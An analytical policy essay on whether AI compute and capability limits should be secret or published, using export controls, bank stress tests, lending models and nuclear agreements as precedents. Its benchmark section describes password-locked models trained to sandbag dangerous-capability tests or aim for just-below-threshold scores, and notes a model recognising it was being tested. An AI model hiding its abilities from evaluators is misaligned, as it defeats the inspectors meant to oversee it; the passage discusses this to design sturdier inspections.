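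Legislatures differ in how much power they give officials to change a limit. The European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold and add other benchmarks without a new vote of the full Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition in SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis. They replaced it with an annual report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would cap how much computing power the largest AI laboratories could devote to self-improving AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust those caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

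If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, officials would have to lower a compute limit by about 36% every quarter to keep the same level of ability out of reach. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall in roughly two and a half years to 10^22, the size at which the MIRI draft starts requiring reports and inspectors. The ban would then cover runs that a small laboratory could afford. Frequent cuts can keep a compute limit useful for a few years, but not indefinitely.

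Fast revision also makes it harder for companies to plan. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes among its criteria whether developers can tell before they start training that the law will cover them. A run that takes four months could begin legally and become a crime before it finished. The simplest solution is to judge each run by the limit in force when it began, but then companies have a reason to start large runs just before a cut. BIS faced a similar problem in 2022, when it refused to delay its rule by six months because it worried that Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile equipment. Requiring approval for large runs would help, since inspectors could refuse one that was obviously timed to beat the cut.

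### Several metrics and a general standard

A rule with two metrics can be weaker than a rule with one if it applies only when both limits are reached. The 2022 chip rule worked this way, so Nvidia escaped it by lowering whichever figure was easier to lower. Under the 2023 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met any of several criteria, and Nvidia had to give up most of the H20's speed to avoid them all. An AI ban should likewise apply to a model that exceeds either the compute limit or a set score on a capability test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute mainly to identify the models that need closer examination.

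Some metrics are also easier to distort than others. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but objected to relying on this one. As 机器之心 reports the argument, customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer could make the figure look worse at almost no cost. Making a finished model score worse on broad tests of ability is harder, because the developer has to either sell a worse product or lie about the results.

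Loss also does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, which normally indicates greater ability, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan fears that such a limit would push laboratories towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which might behave worse. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour and the largest had the best. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A similar problem arose with the H20, when Nvidia restored the connection speed as soon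 as BIS stopped measuring it.

No set of metrics will cover everything, so a government can also keep a general standard for the cases they miss. Members of the missile regime normally refuse to export any missile, whatever its range, if they think the buyer means to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that would let the state order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. An AI ban could likewise use the MIRI draft's prohibition on superintelligence "by any means" against a dangerous system that had used very little compute.

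A general standard brings back the problem of fair notice, which the law can reduce by attaching different consequences to the standard and the published limit. Officials could order a company that violated the standard to stop, and prosecute only if it continued. Companies that exceeded the published limit could face criminal penalties immediately. A developer that had trained a dangerous model below the limit would lose the model and the money spent on it, but nobody would go to prison for breaking a rule they had no way to apply.

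## Does a secret threshold prevent such engineering?

Nvidia could design the H20 to fall about 1% below the export limit because the limit was public. A company that does not know the limit cannot aim that precisely, but it will still weigh the profit from a stronger model against the chance of breaking the law. Simple arithmetic shows how its choice might differ under secret and published thresholds.

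### A developer that has to guess

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a single score, x, measures both how capable and how dangerous a model is. A developer can build anything up to x = 130 and earns 10 ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra point is worth a little less than the last. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer pays a penalty of 8, in the same units as its earnings.

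The government keeps the threshold secret. The developer knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 120, so a model of capability x in that range has a chance of (x − 60)/60 of being illegal. The developer's expected payoff is:

10 ln(x) − 8 × (x − 60)/60

At capability x, one more point earns about 10/x and adds 8/60 to the expected penalty. These amounts are equal at x = 75, where the developer earns 43.2 minus an expected penalty of 2, or 41.2. Stopping at 60 would be safe but would leave only 40.9, and going to 130 would leave 48.7 − 8 = 40.7. The developer therefore picks 75 and has a 25% chance of unknowingly breaking the law.

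If the government instead publishes a limit of 75, the developer stops there and keeps the full 43.2. The model is exactly as strong as it was under secrecy, but nobody has broken the law by accident. This is fairer, and it also avoids the one in four chance under the secret threshold that a banned system now exists.

Secrecy does worse if the penalty is only 5. An extra point of capability is then worth more than the added risk up to 120. Beyond 120 the developer is certain to be over the threshold, so going further adds no risk and it continues to 130, where it keeps 48.7 − 5 = 43.7. It would still stop at a published limit of 90, because it would keep 45.0 there.

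| Penalty | What the developer builds under secrecy | Chance of breaking the law | Lowest published limit it would obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 | 100% | 79 |
| 8 | 75 | 25% | 59 |
| 10 | 60 | 0% | 48 |

For every penalty in the table, a published threshold can hold the developer to a lower level than a secret one does. A developer that obeys a known limit avoids the penalty entirely, whereas one that is careful under a secret limit may only reduce its chance of being penalized.

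With a penalty of 8, a developer that had to guess the limit would build only to 75, while one that knew the limit was 90, the middle of the range, would build up to 90. But a government that wants developers to stop at 75 can publish 75. Secrecy helps here only if officials cannot get a strict limit adopted openly, perhaps because companies would lobby against it, and they would then be using secrecy to win an argument over policy.

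The restraint also depends on what the developer believes, which officials do not control. If a leak persuaded the developer that the threshold was at least 90, it would go straight from 75 to 90. Companies will differ in how seriously they take the penalty. One whose lawyers expect to reduce the penalty from 8 to 5 would build up to 130, while a more cautious rival would stop at 75. Secrecy would therefore put the most reckless company in the lead, whereas a published limit of 90 would stop both at 90.

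The example leaves out fear of prison, which might make executives far more careful than a calculation of average profit implies, so they might stay well below 60. But executives that afraid of prison would also obey a very strict published limit, and they would know they had obeyed it.

### When companies can fool the measurement

So far, we have assumed that x is the danger itself and that officials can measure it perfectly. In practice, they measure a proxy, and secrecy becomes more useful when a company can improve its score on the proxy without reducing the danger.

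Suppose the published limit is still 75 and the penalty is still 8, but officials estimate x with a test. The developer can spend 2 to adapt a model so that it scores 30 points too low. A model with a true capability of 105 then scores 75. The developer keeps 46.5 − 2 = 44.5 by cheating, compared with 43.2 for an honest model at the limit, so it cheats.

Now suppose that there are three possible tests, and officials pick one at random after the developer has finished the model. Adapting the model to each test costs 2. The developer's choices are:

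| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Build an honest model at 75 | 43.2 |
| Build to 105 and adapt to all three tests | 40.5 |
| Build to 105 and adapt to two | 39.9 |
| Build to 105 and adapt to one | 39.2 |

Honesty is now the best choice, although the limit of 75 is still public. The government has hidden only which test it will use.

Secrecy would have been hard to apply to Nvidia's chips. If the Commerce Department had named connection speed as the metric but hidden the 600 GB/s threshold, Nvidia could still have slowed the connection, though it would have had to guess by how much. Hiding the metric as well would have left every chip exporter unsure which products needed a licence.

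Secrecy would do little for a compute limit either, because better algorithms weaken a secret limit as fast as a published one. A laboratory might stay further below a limit it doesn't know, but a lower published limit would have the same effect.

### Where to put the police

The economist Edward Lazear studied a similar choice in schools. Teachers who know exactly what an exam covers may teach only that. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares this choice with that of police who want to stop speeding and must decide whether to reveal where they are.

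Suppose ten patrols each watch one mile of a 100-mile road. Speeding along a mile is worth $10 to a driver, and the fine is $200. If the police hide, each mile carries a 10% chance of a fine, or $20 on average, so nobody speeds. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down for those ten miles and speed along the other 90.

With a fine of $50, the result reverses. If the police are hidden, the average fine for speeding is only $5 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the positions would at least slow them down on the ten patrolled miles. Hiding the police spreads the threat of a fine over the whole road, so it works only if the average fine is still high enough to deter drivers.

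Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning difficult will give up if they have to prepare for everything, so the school should tell them exactly what the exam requires. A vaguer standard works better for more able students, because they will study the whole subject.

By this logic, a weak AI regulator with few inspectors and small fines should announce a short list of dangerous abilities that it will always test for, while a strong one could reserve the right to test for anything. A ban with long prison sentences is closer to the strong regulator's case, provided that inspectors test often enough for companies to take the threat seriously.

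But in Lazear's example, drivers know the speed limit, and the police hide only which miles they are watching. The equivalent for AI is to publish the threshold and hide which data centres inspectors will visit next, or which questions they will ask a finished model.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

American bank regulators have argued for years about how much of a test to reveal. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to check every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed designs a hypothetical recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose.

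Since 2020 the stress test result has helped determine how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, each large bank must have. It does this through the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines the buffer as the fall in the bank's main capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point in the imagined recession, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank whose ratio fell from 12% to 9%, and whose planned dividends equalled 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, would get a buffer of 3.5%.

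The Fed's models are proxies and can be wrong. If one underestimates the losses on a certain kind of property loan, a bank that knows this can make more of those loans and look safer than it is. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents an economic model of the regulator's choice in which revealing the test leads banks to game it this way, but hiding it can make them avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing.

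The regulator can remove that fear by making the secret test easier. Even then, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be better than none, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital would not do much harm. Disclosure can also be partial. A regulator could, for instance, say it expects losses above 5% on a certain kind of loan without publishing the equation behind the estimate.

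The condition about cost favours secrecy for AI, since a dangerous system could do far more harm than a bank that is short of capital. Secrecy would still discourage useful work, because a laboratory that feared failing an unknown test might abandon a harmless medical model, just as a bank might refuse a good loan. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would probably accept that loss, but they would still need a reason to prefer secrecy to a stricter published rule.

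The Fed gradually became less secretive about its models. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), it provided only a broad description of them until 2018. From 2019 it released more about certain equations and key variables, and showed what the models would predict for hypothetical loan portfolios. It kept the rest secret, partly because it worried that banks would copy its models and so share all its mistakes.

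In December 2024 the Fed announced it would propose more disclosure. That same month, industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued for more transparency and a say in how the Fed makes the rules. The groups complained that the opaque models made capital requirements volatile (Hintze, 2026).

In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing full documentation of its models every year and inviting comments on any important change before making it. It would also publish a draft of each imagined recession. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the documentation would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives staff had considered. A bank could then work out much of its own result in advance. The Fed thought this would help banks plan and lend more, and asked whether it should write the models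 into its regulations.

Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, opposed making the tests more transparent ahead of time, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* reported in September 2025. He also thought public consultation would slow the Fed down. In February 2026 the board voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he said consultation would make the tests "stagnate" and that the frozen buffers showed this was already happening.

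On 30 September 2026 the board approved the reforms by six votes to one, over Barr's opposition (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account is 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed must now ask for comments every year on the hypothetical recessions it uses in the tests and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will average the last two years' results for each bank that took the test in both. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. Barr warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less able to withstand losses.

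It is too early to know whether Barr was right. All the large banks passed the 2026 test, but they had also passed before, and the frozen buffers gave them little reason to game that year's result. Better evidence will come once regulators use the published models to set banks' capital requirements.

Each bank's capital requirement was public throughout this dispute. The two sides disagreed about how much banks should know about the method used to set it. Barr's worry about delay also applies to AI compute limits, which need frequent cuts. A regulator that consulted for months on each change would fall behind, but it could consult once on a formula for lowering the limit and then apply the formula automatically.

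Regulators can limit gaming without much secrecy by fixing what they will test before they reveal the test. A bank that saw the Fed's recession scenario early could adjust its balance sheet to do better under it. It cannot do that if the Fed tests its accounts as of a date before the scenario is published, and the 2025 proposal included a change to the date of the accounts. Similarly, an AI inspector could take a sealed copy of a model before choosing the test questions. The company could then read the questions the next day without affecting the result.

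### The people a hidden rule turns away

Companies will try to work out a secret rule, and their wrong guesses can make the rule less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using the example of a bank that decides who gets a loan. Applicants can make themselves look more creditworthy, at some cost, without becoming more likely to repay.

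Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose true score is at least 60, but applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points, so it sets its bar at 70. If it publishes the bar, an applicant with a true score of 65 inflates their score to 70 and gets the loan, while someone at 55 can reach only 65 and is refused. The bank makes the right decision both times, even though one of the applicants gamed the test.

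If the bank keeps the bar secret, the applicant at 65 has to guess it. One who guesses 66 will stop at 66 and fail, while one who guesses 80 will decide it is out of reach, change nothing, and fail too. The bank has raised its bar to allow for gaming that applicants do not know how to do.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity, which is the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. They measured it on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated how applicants would change six details of their finances. When each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy made the bank about 9 percentage points less accurate. With 4,096 earlier decisions, the loss was still about 4 points.

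In the simulation, the bank also turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule when the rule was secret and they knew very little about it. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to model what individual applicants might learn from their contacts. One applicant would have got the loan by reporting true figures, but had mostly seen refusals, so changed the figures and was turned down. A small AI company would have a similar disadvantage against six large ones whose staff regularly talk to the regulator.

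The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy makes the bank more accurate. In their model, secrecy changes results only from approval to refusal, and some of the people newly refused would not have repaid. Accuracy treats wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals as equally bad, but an AI regulator might think approving a dangerous model is a thousand times worse than refusing a safe one. That regulator might accept a 9-point loss of accuracy if it consisted of wrongful refusals.

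The regulator could instead publish a higher bar. If the bank in the example raised its published bar from 70 to 75, it would turn away more good and bad risks, and nobody would waste effort on a wrong guess. The secret bar has a clear advantage only when it refuses more bad risks for each good one than a higher published bar would, and a regulator cannot count on that unless it can predict what applicants will guess.

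### Hidden questions and a public pass mark

The questions in AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, need protecting because a model that has seen them during training may remember the answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, wrote more than a thousand new maths problems to match a popular public set for schoolchildren. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little difference.

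Scale AI made a similar comparison in 2025 with SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to fix and extend real software. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23% of the tasks based on public code but about 15% of those based on private code bought from start-ups. Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 18% of the private ones. Part of the gap may be because the private code was harder to work on. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on an older public coding test, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

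Those companies wanted high scores, but under a ban, a developer would want a dangerous model to score low and could train it to get the known questions wrong. Hidden questions make that harder, but a developer that knows what subject they cover can still train the model to hide its ability. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues used artificial questions to train models to perform badly on dangerous topics unless a prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models also did badly on a separate set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

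Inspectors therefore need more than secret questions. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who studied password-locked models in the same year, found that training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. An inspector with access to the model's internal parameters could do this before testing it. Knowing about this in advance would not help the company much.

The pass mark is different because knowing it doesn't help a developer answer the questions. If the law bans any model that can solve 60% of a set of problems in virus design, an honest developer needs that figure to know when to stop. A dishonest developer could use it too. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could aim for a particular score, so the developer could have its model target 59%, which might look less suspicious than zero. Hiding the pass mark would prevent this, but the developer could instead copy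 the scores of an older model that inspectors had already approved.

Hidden questions do bring back a little of the bad luck in the first example. Suppose a model can solve 55% of the problems inspectors might ask, and the ban starts at 60%. If they ask 100 problems chosen at random, the model has about an 18% chance of scoring at least 60% and appearing to fall under the ban. If they ask 1,000, the chance is less than 0.1%. A regulator can therefore make accidental breaches rare by asking enough questions, without revealing any of them. It can also publish practice problems of the same difficulty, where these are harmless, so that developers can estimate their models' scores during training.

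Secret test questions are less likely to stay secret each time they are used. To test a model that runs on a company's own computers, an outsider has to send the questions there, and the company could keep a copy. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test made of visual puzzles, calls one of its puzzle sets "semi-private" for this reason. Inspectors could avoid the problem by testing models on computers they control or by writing new questions for each round.

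A developer can raise its score even on questions that nobody has seen before by testing many versions of a model and keeping the best one. On the website LMArena, visitors write their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Meta could keep the version voters liked best without knowing the questions in advance. The version Meta first promoted was tuned for conversation and ranked second, while the version the public could download later ranked about 32nd.

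An AI regulator would have to prevent the same thing by limiting how many versions a company could submit and telling it only whether each one had passed. The company would also have to release the exact version that inspectors tested. If a version failed, the company would know which published limit it had exceeded, but not which of the model's answers had shown this.

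## How do nonproliferation regimes use confidential annexes?

Nonproliferation agreements, which are meant to stop dangerous weapons and technology from spreading, have kept many of their operative details confidential, even though hiding the terms of a treaty has been contrary to international law for about a century. Governments that sign a treaty have to agree on its wording, so they can hide it only from outsiders, whereas a regulator can hide test questions from the company being tested.

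### The duty to publish treaties

During the First World War, governments used secret treaties to bring other states into the fighting and to divide their expected gains. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League, which would then publish it. No treaty would be binding "until so registered" (quoted in Donaldson 2017, *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*).

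France and Belgium got around the rule within a year. In September 1920 they concluded a military accord but registered only the letters in which they approved it. The League's secretary-general, Eric Drummond, decided that his staff would have to assume the accord broke no League rule and "rely on the pledged word" of the two governments.

The UN Charter has a weaker rule. Article 102 (*Chapter XVI*) still requires members to register their treaties so that the UN can publish them. The only penalty for failing to register a treaty is that members cannot invoke it before a UN body, such as the International Court of Justice. The treaty still binds them, and a state can enforce it by suspending its own obligations or by going to a tribunal outside the UN.

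A classified annex to an AI treaty would breach Article 102 of the UN Charter without losing its legal force. The drafters might avoid the breach by registering a treaty that lets a technical body set the limits, because Article 102 covers treaties and agreements but does not mention decisions made under them. Britain and France similarly put part of an agreement in a public text between the wars and the rest in secret "technical" documents.

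Donaldson found that governments hid treaties for many reasons. Some wanted an advantage over military or commercial rivals, and others feared opposition at home or wanted to conceal that one party was subordinate to the other. Some officials came to believe that secrecy could help keep the peace.

Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, estimates that the United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year. Goitein counted 807 between 2004 and 2014, or more than 70 a year, so the two presumably define secrecy differently. Deeks found that most of the American agreements that have become public were consistent with the UN Charter, though she accepts that worse ones may have remained secret.

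She thinks secrecy is reasonable when disclosure would defeat an agreement's purpose, and more troubling when governments use it to avoid public opposition. A government trying to avoid opposition could easily claim that disclosure would defeat the agreement's purpose. If it classified a compute limit because voters would find it too lax, it would probably say it was protecting national security.

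### CoCom's lists

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to communist countries through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), CoCom had no treaty and perhaps no written founding agreement, so there was nothing to register with the UN.

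CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. The strictest part of the industrial list named goods that no member would sell to the communist bloc unless every other member agreed. In 1958 an MP asked Britain's trade minister to publish the goods he planned to propose for control. Hansard's *HC Deb 27 March 1958 vol 585 c63W* (1958) records the minister's whole answer: "No. Such lists are always confidential."

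By the 1970s this confidentiality hid very little from the Soviet Union. Exporters had to know what they could not sell, so some members published national lists that were almost identical to CoCom's. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so a reader could get CoCom's industrial list by crossing those out.

CoCom's secrecy largely protected member governments from their own voters. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a view that publicity might force some members to leave because of domestic pressure or a conflict with national law. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to justify the embargo openly and the French would not acknowledge the organisation in public.

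This secrecy made members suspicious of one another. American executives believed that European and Japanese companies were ignoring the rules, sometimes with their governments' help. Other members called France the worst offender, but French officials denied it and blamed Britain. The evidence was mostly anecdotal, and governments dealt with suspected violations privately, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

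Companies also learned about changes at different times, depending on their country. GAO's *Advising U.S. Business of Policy Changes* (1990), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that American officials treated everything from the reviews of the list as "COCOM restricted", a label with no formal definition. They told companies nothing until a change appeared in the official gazette. Dutch officials telephoned the companies concerned, and German and Japanese officials answered questions from businesses.

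In July 1989 British and Dutch manufacturers began marketing oscilloscopes in restricted countries because they knew CoCom would free the instruments for export in October. An American competitor learned this from its European subsidiary, but the US government at first refused it licences to demonstrate its own product. Five years earlier, the British MP Paddy Ashdown had made the opposite complaint. He said the Pentagon published briefing papers on the CoCom talks so that American industry could comment, and he asked for the same service in Britain (Hansard, *HC Deb 04 July 1984 vol 63 cc295-6*, 1984).

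Uneven disclosure could do more damage under an AI treaty. If one government warned its companies that the coalition was about to cut the compute limit, those companies could start large training runs before the cut, while companies elsewhere would learn of it too late to do the same. A treaty with confidential limits would need a common rule on what each government may tell its companies, and when.

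### The attachments to nuclear safeguards agreements

The IAEA separates public from confidential detail more carefully than CoCom did. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement that lets the agency inspect their civilian nuclear sites. The model text for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is public and contains some exact thresholds. For example, a state may ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium from inspection.

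The model leaves other details to Subsidiary Arrangements, which the agency and the state can change without amending the agreement. These details include another threshold. A state must send a special report if it believes it may have lost more than a set amount of nuclear material. The IAEA's blank template, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974), puts that limit in a separate attachment for each facility and gives the state 72 hours to report. So the public can look up the significant quantity, the agency's rough figure for a bomb's worth of material, but not how much can go missing from a particular plant before the government has to report it.

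| Document | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreement | General duties, exemptions and the agency's powers | Everyone |
| Blank template for Subsidiary Arrangements | Standard procedures and deadlines | Everyone |
| Completed arrangements and facility attachments | Loss limits and inspection details for each site | The state and the agency, and in practice the plant's operator |
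| Information from inspections | What inspectors measured and found | The state, agency staff who need it, and the agency's governing board where necessary |

Confidentiality protects plant designs and their owners' commercial secrets. It may also stop a thief from learning how much material he could take before anyone had to report a loss. The IAEA tells outsiders that the confidential documents exist, and a table in its *Facilities Under Agency Safeguards or Containing Safeguarded Material on 31 December 2000* shows which facilities had arrangements in force. This is signposting, and here the people who have to comply can also read the limit.

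Other governments cannot check for themselves whether the limits at a rival's plant are strict enough, so they have to trust the agency, although the public template helps them. In 2003 Iran accepted a newer version of the standard rule on new facilities, which requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build. In 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the older version, which required the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2009 it disclosed that it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

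The IAEA said that Iran could not drop the newer rule on its own. The model agreement supports the agency's position, since it provides for changes to Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State". Outsiders could follow this dispute because the standard wording was public, even though Iran's completed arrangements were confidential. An AI treaty body could likewise publish a template for its agreements with data centres and keep only each site's details confidential.

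### Iran's confidential documents

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The parties published the main text, which included many numerical limits. For example, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and could enrich to no more than 3.67%. The deal was a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, so Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires treaties to be registered and published, did not apply. Three confidential documents or groups of documents then caused trouble.

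One confidential arrangement concerned Parchin, a military site where inspectors suspected that Iran had once done weapons research. A road map that the IAEA (2015) published alongside the nuclear deal with Iran mentioned "a separate arrangement" for resolving old questions but did not include it. In August 2015, according to RFE/RL, the Associated Press reported seeing a draft under which Iranian inspectors would inspect the site. John Boehner, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, asked why Congress had not received these "secret side agreements", according to The Jordan Times.

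Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, replied that he had a legal duty to keep the arrangement confidential, as he did for "hundreds" of others, and that it was technically sound and did not weaken the agency's standards (Amano, 2015, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*). That September, Iranian technicians took samples at Parchin with no inspector present, and the agency said that its monitoring ensured the samples were authentic. Such confidentiality was routine for the agency, but in Washington it looked like a special favour to Iran. Amano could not release the text to correct that impression, or to prove that the arrangement was sound, without breaching his duty of confidentiality.

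The second document was Iran's long-term plan for enriching uranium. Iran gave it to the IAEA, and the main text bound Iran to follow it. The other parties knew its contents, and American officials said they had briefed interested members of Congress. In July 2016 the Associated Press obtained the plan and reported that Iran would start replacing its 5,060 working centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced ones in January 2027. The AP estimated that this could cut the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb from a year to six months or less.

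President Obama had already said publicly that this time would shrink in the deal's later years, so the leak mainly added dates and quantities, but these were future thresholds. Secrecy may have protected some of Iran's technical plans, but it also kept the public from judging how quickly the limits would loosen. An AI treaty would have the same defect if it published its current compute limit and kept the schedule for raising it confidential.

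The last group was the decisions of the Joint Commission, in which the parties settled how to apply the deal. Its work was confidential unless its members decided otherwise. On 1 September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that the commission had secretly granted Iran exemptions. Uranium in certain kinds of waste would not count towards the 300 kg limit. Iran could also keep 19 hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) larger than the published maximum of six cubic metres.

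The institute's president, David Albright, complained that the exemptions favoured Iran and could become precedents for more. The US government answered that the commission had not loosened the deal, because Iran could not use the exempted uranium to make a bomb quickly. That may well have been true, and leaving uranium out of the total is sensible if it is too hard to recover from waste. But people who had read the published 300 kg limit did not know how the parties were counting, and they learned of the change from critics of the deal.

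In December 2016 the commission let the IAEA publish the decisions. By then its members had spent almost four months defending documents that nobody else could read, and Donald Trump, who had promised to tear up the deal, was about to become president. He withdrew from it in 2018. The secrecy gave opponents of the deal an extra argument, but Trump had many other objections, so it would be wrong to blame the secrecy for his withdrawal.

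These decisions are the closest parallel to what could go wrong with a public compute limit. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and its technical body privately decides that computation spent on failed attempts does not count. The published limit stays the same, but companies that know about the decision can do more training than the public thinks the law allows. The technical body could prevent this by publishing each counting rule when it adopts it, without naming the company that requested it.

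### A test ban without a definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no secret annex. Its central rule is public and forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

Weapons scientists do experiments that release very small amounts of nuclear energy, and during the test ban negotiations the nuclear powers disagreed about which kinds to keep. The United States considered allowing tests equivalent to up to about 2 kg of TNT, while France wanted a limit of hundreds of tonnes. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would accept a ban on tests of any size, and the others came to support this "zero yield" standard. American officials later said they had thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

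The United States interprets the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a "zero yield" ban, which prohibits experiments that produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction but allows subcritical experiments, which stop short of one. This rule is not in the treaty's text, so American opponents of ratification have argued that Russia and China may be following a looser one. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

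In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield, which Russia denied. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

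In February 2026 a US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT that the network can reliably detect, and the data were not enough to identify their cause.

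A definition would have settled what the treaty bans, but not that accusation, because a very small test is hard to detect whatever the treaty calls it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a simpler dispute under their 1974 treaty, which publicly limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Both sides knew the limit and disagreed only about the size of the explosions, so in 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The treaty came into force in 1990.

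If a ban on "superintelligence" set no numerical threshold, an accused government could deny either that the training run took place or that the system was superintelligent. A published compute limit would remove only the second defence.

### When the rival has to know the limit

CoCom's members were allies who wanted to keep technology from a common opponent, whereas an AI treaty between the United States and China would require opponents to share the secret with each other. Each government would have to know the compute limit to obey it, and each has laboratories skilled enough to get the most out of a training run just below it. A classified annex could hide the limit from smaller countries and criminal groups, but not from the two states most able to exploit it.

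Nonproarchive's *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023) summarises a British memo, from when the allies were planning CoCom's replacement, about a "side agreement" on highly sensitive items that should not go to Russia. The US State Department had supplied its list of items in confidence. Russia then became a founding member of the replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which publishes its control lists. Allies can hide from a rival the list of items they want to deny it, but then they can't expect the rival to help enforce that list.

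If only the treaty's technical body knew the limit, neither government would be likely to sign a rule it could not read, and neither could tell its own laboratories how to comply. Many people would also need to know the limit. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, has each member's national agency keep in contact with researchers in nearby fields and tell them which categories of research the treaty restricts. If the coalition banned a training method, scientists in both countries would need to hear about it.

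A banned method is much harder to share with a rival than a numerical threshold. Suppose American researchers discover a cheap way to train a dangerous system. If their government asks China to help ban the method, Chinese experts learn that it works. If the American government says nothing, a Chinese laboratory may find the method independently and use it without knowing that anyone thinks it dangerous. Western governments faced a similar choice over the Novichok nerve agents.

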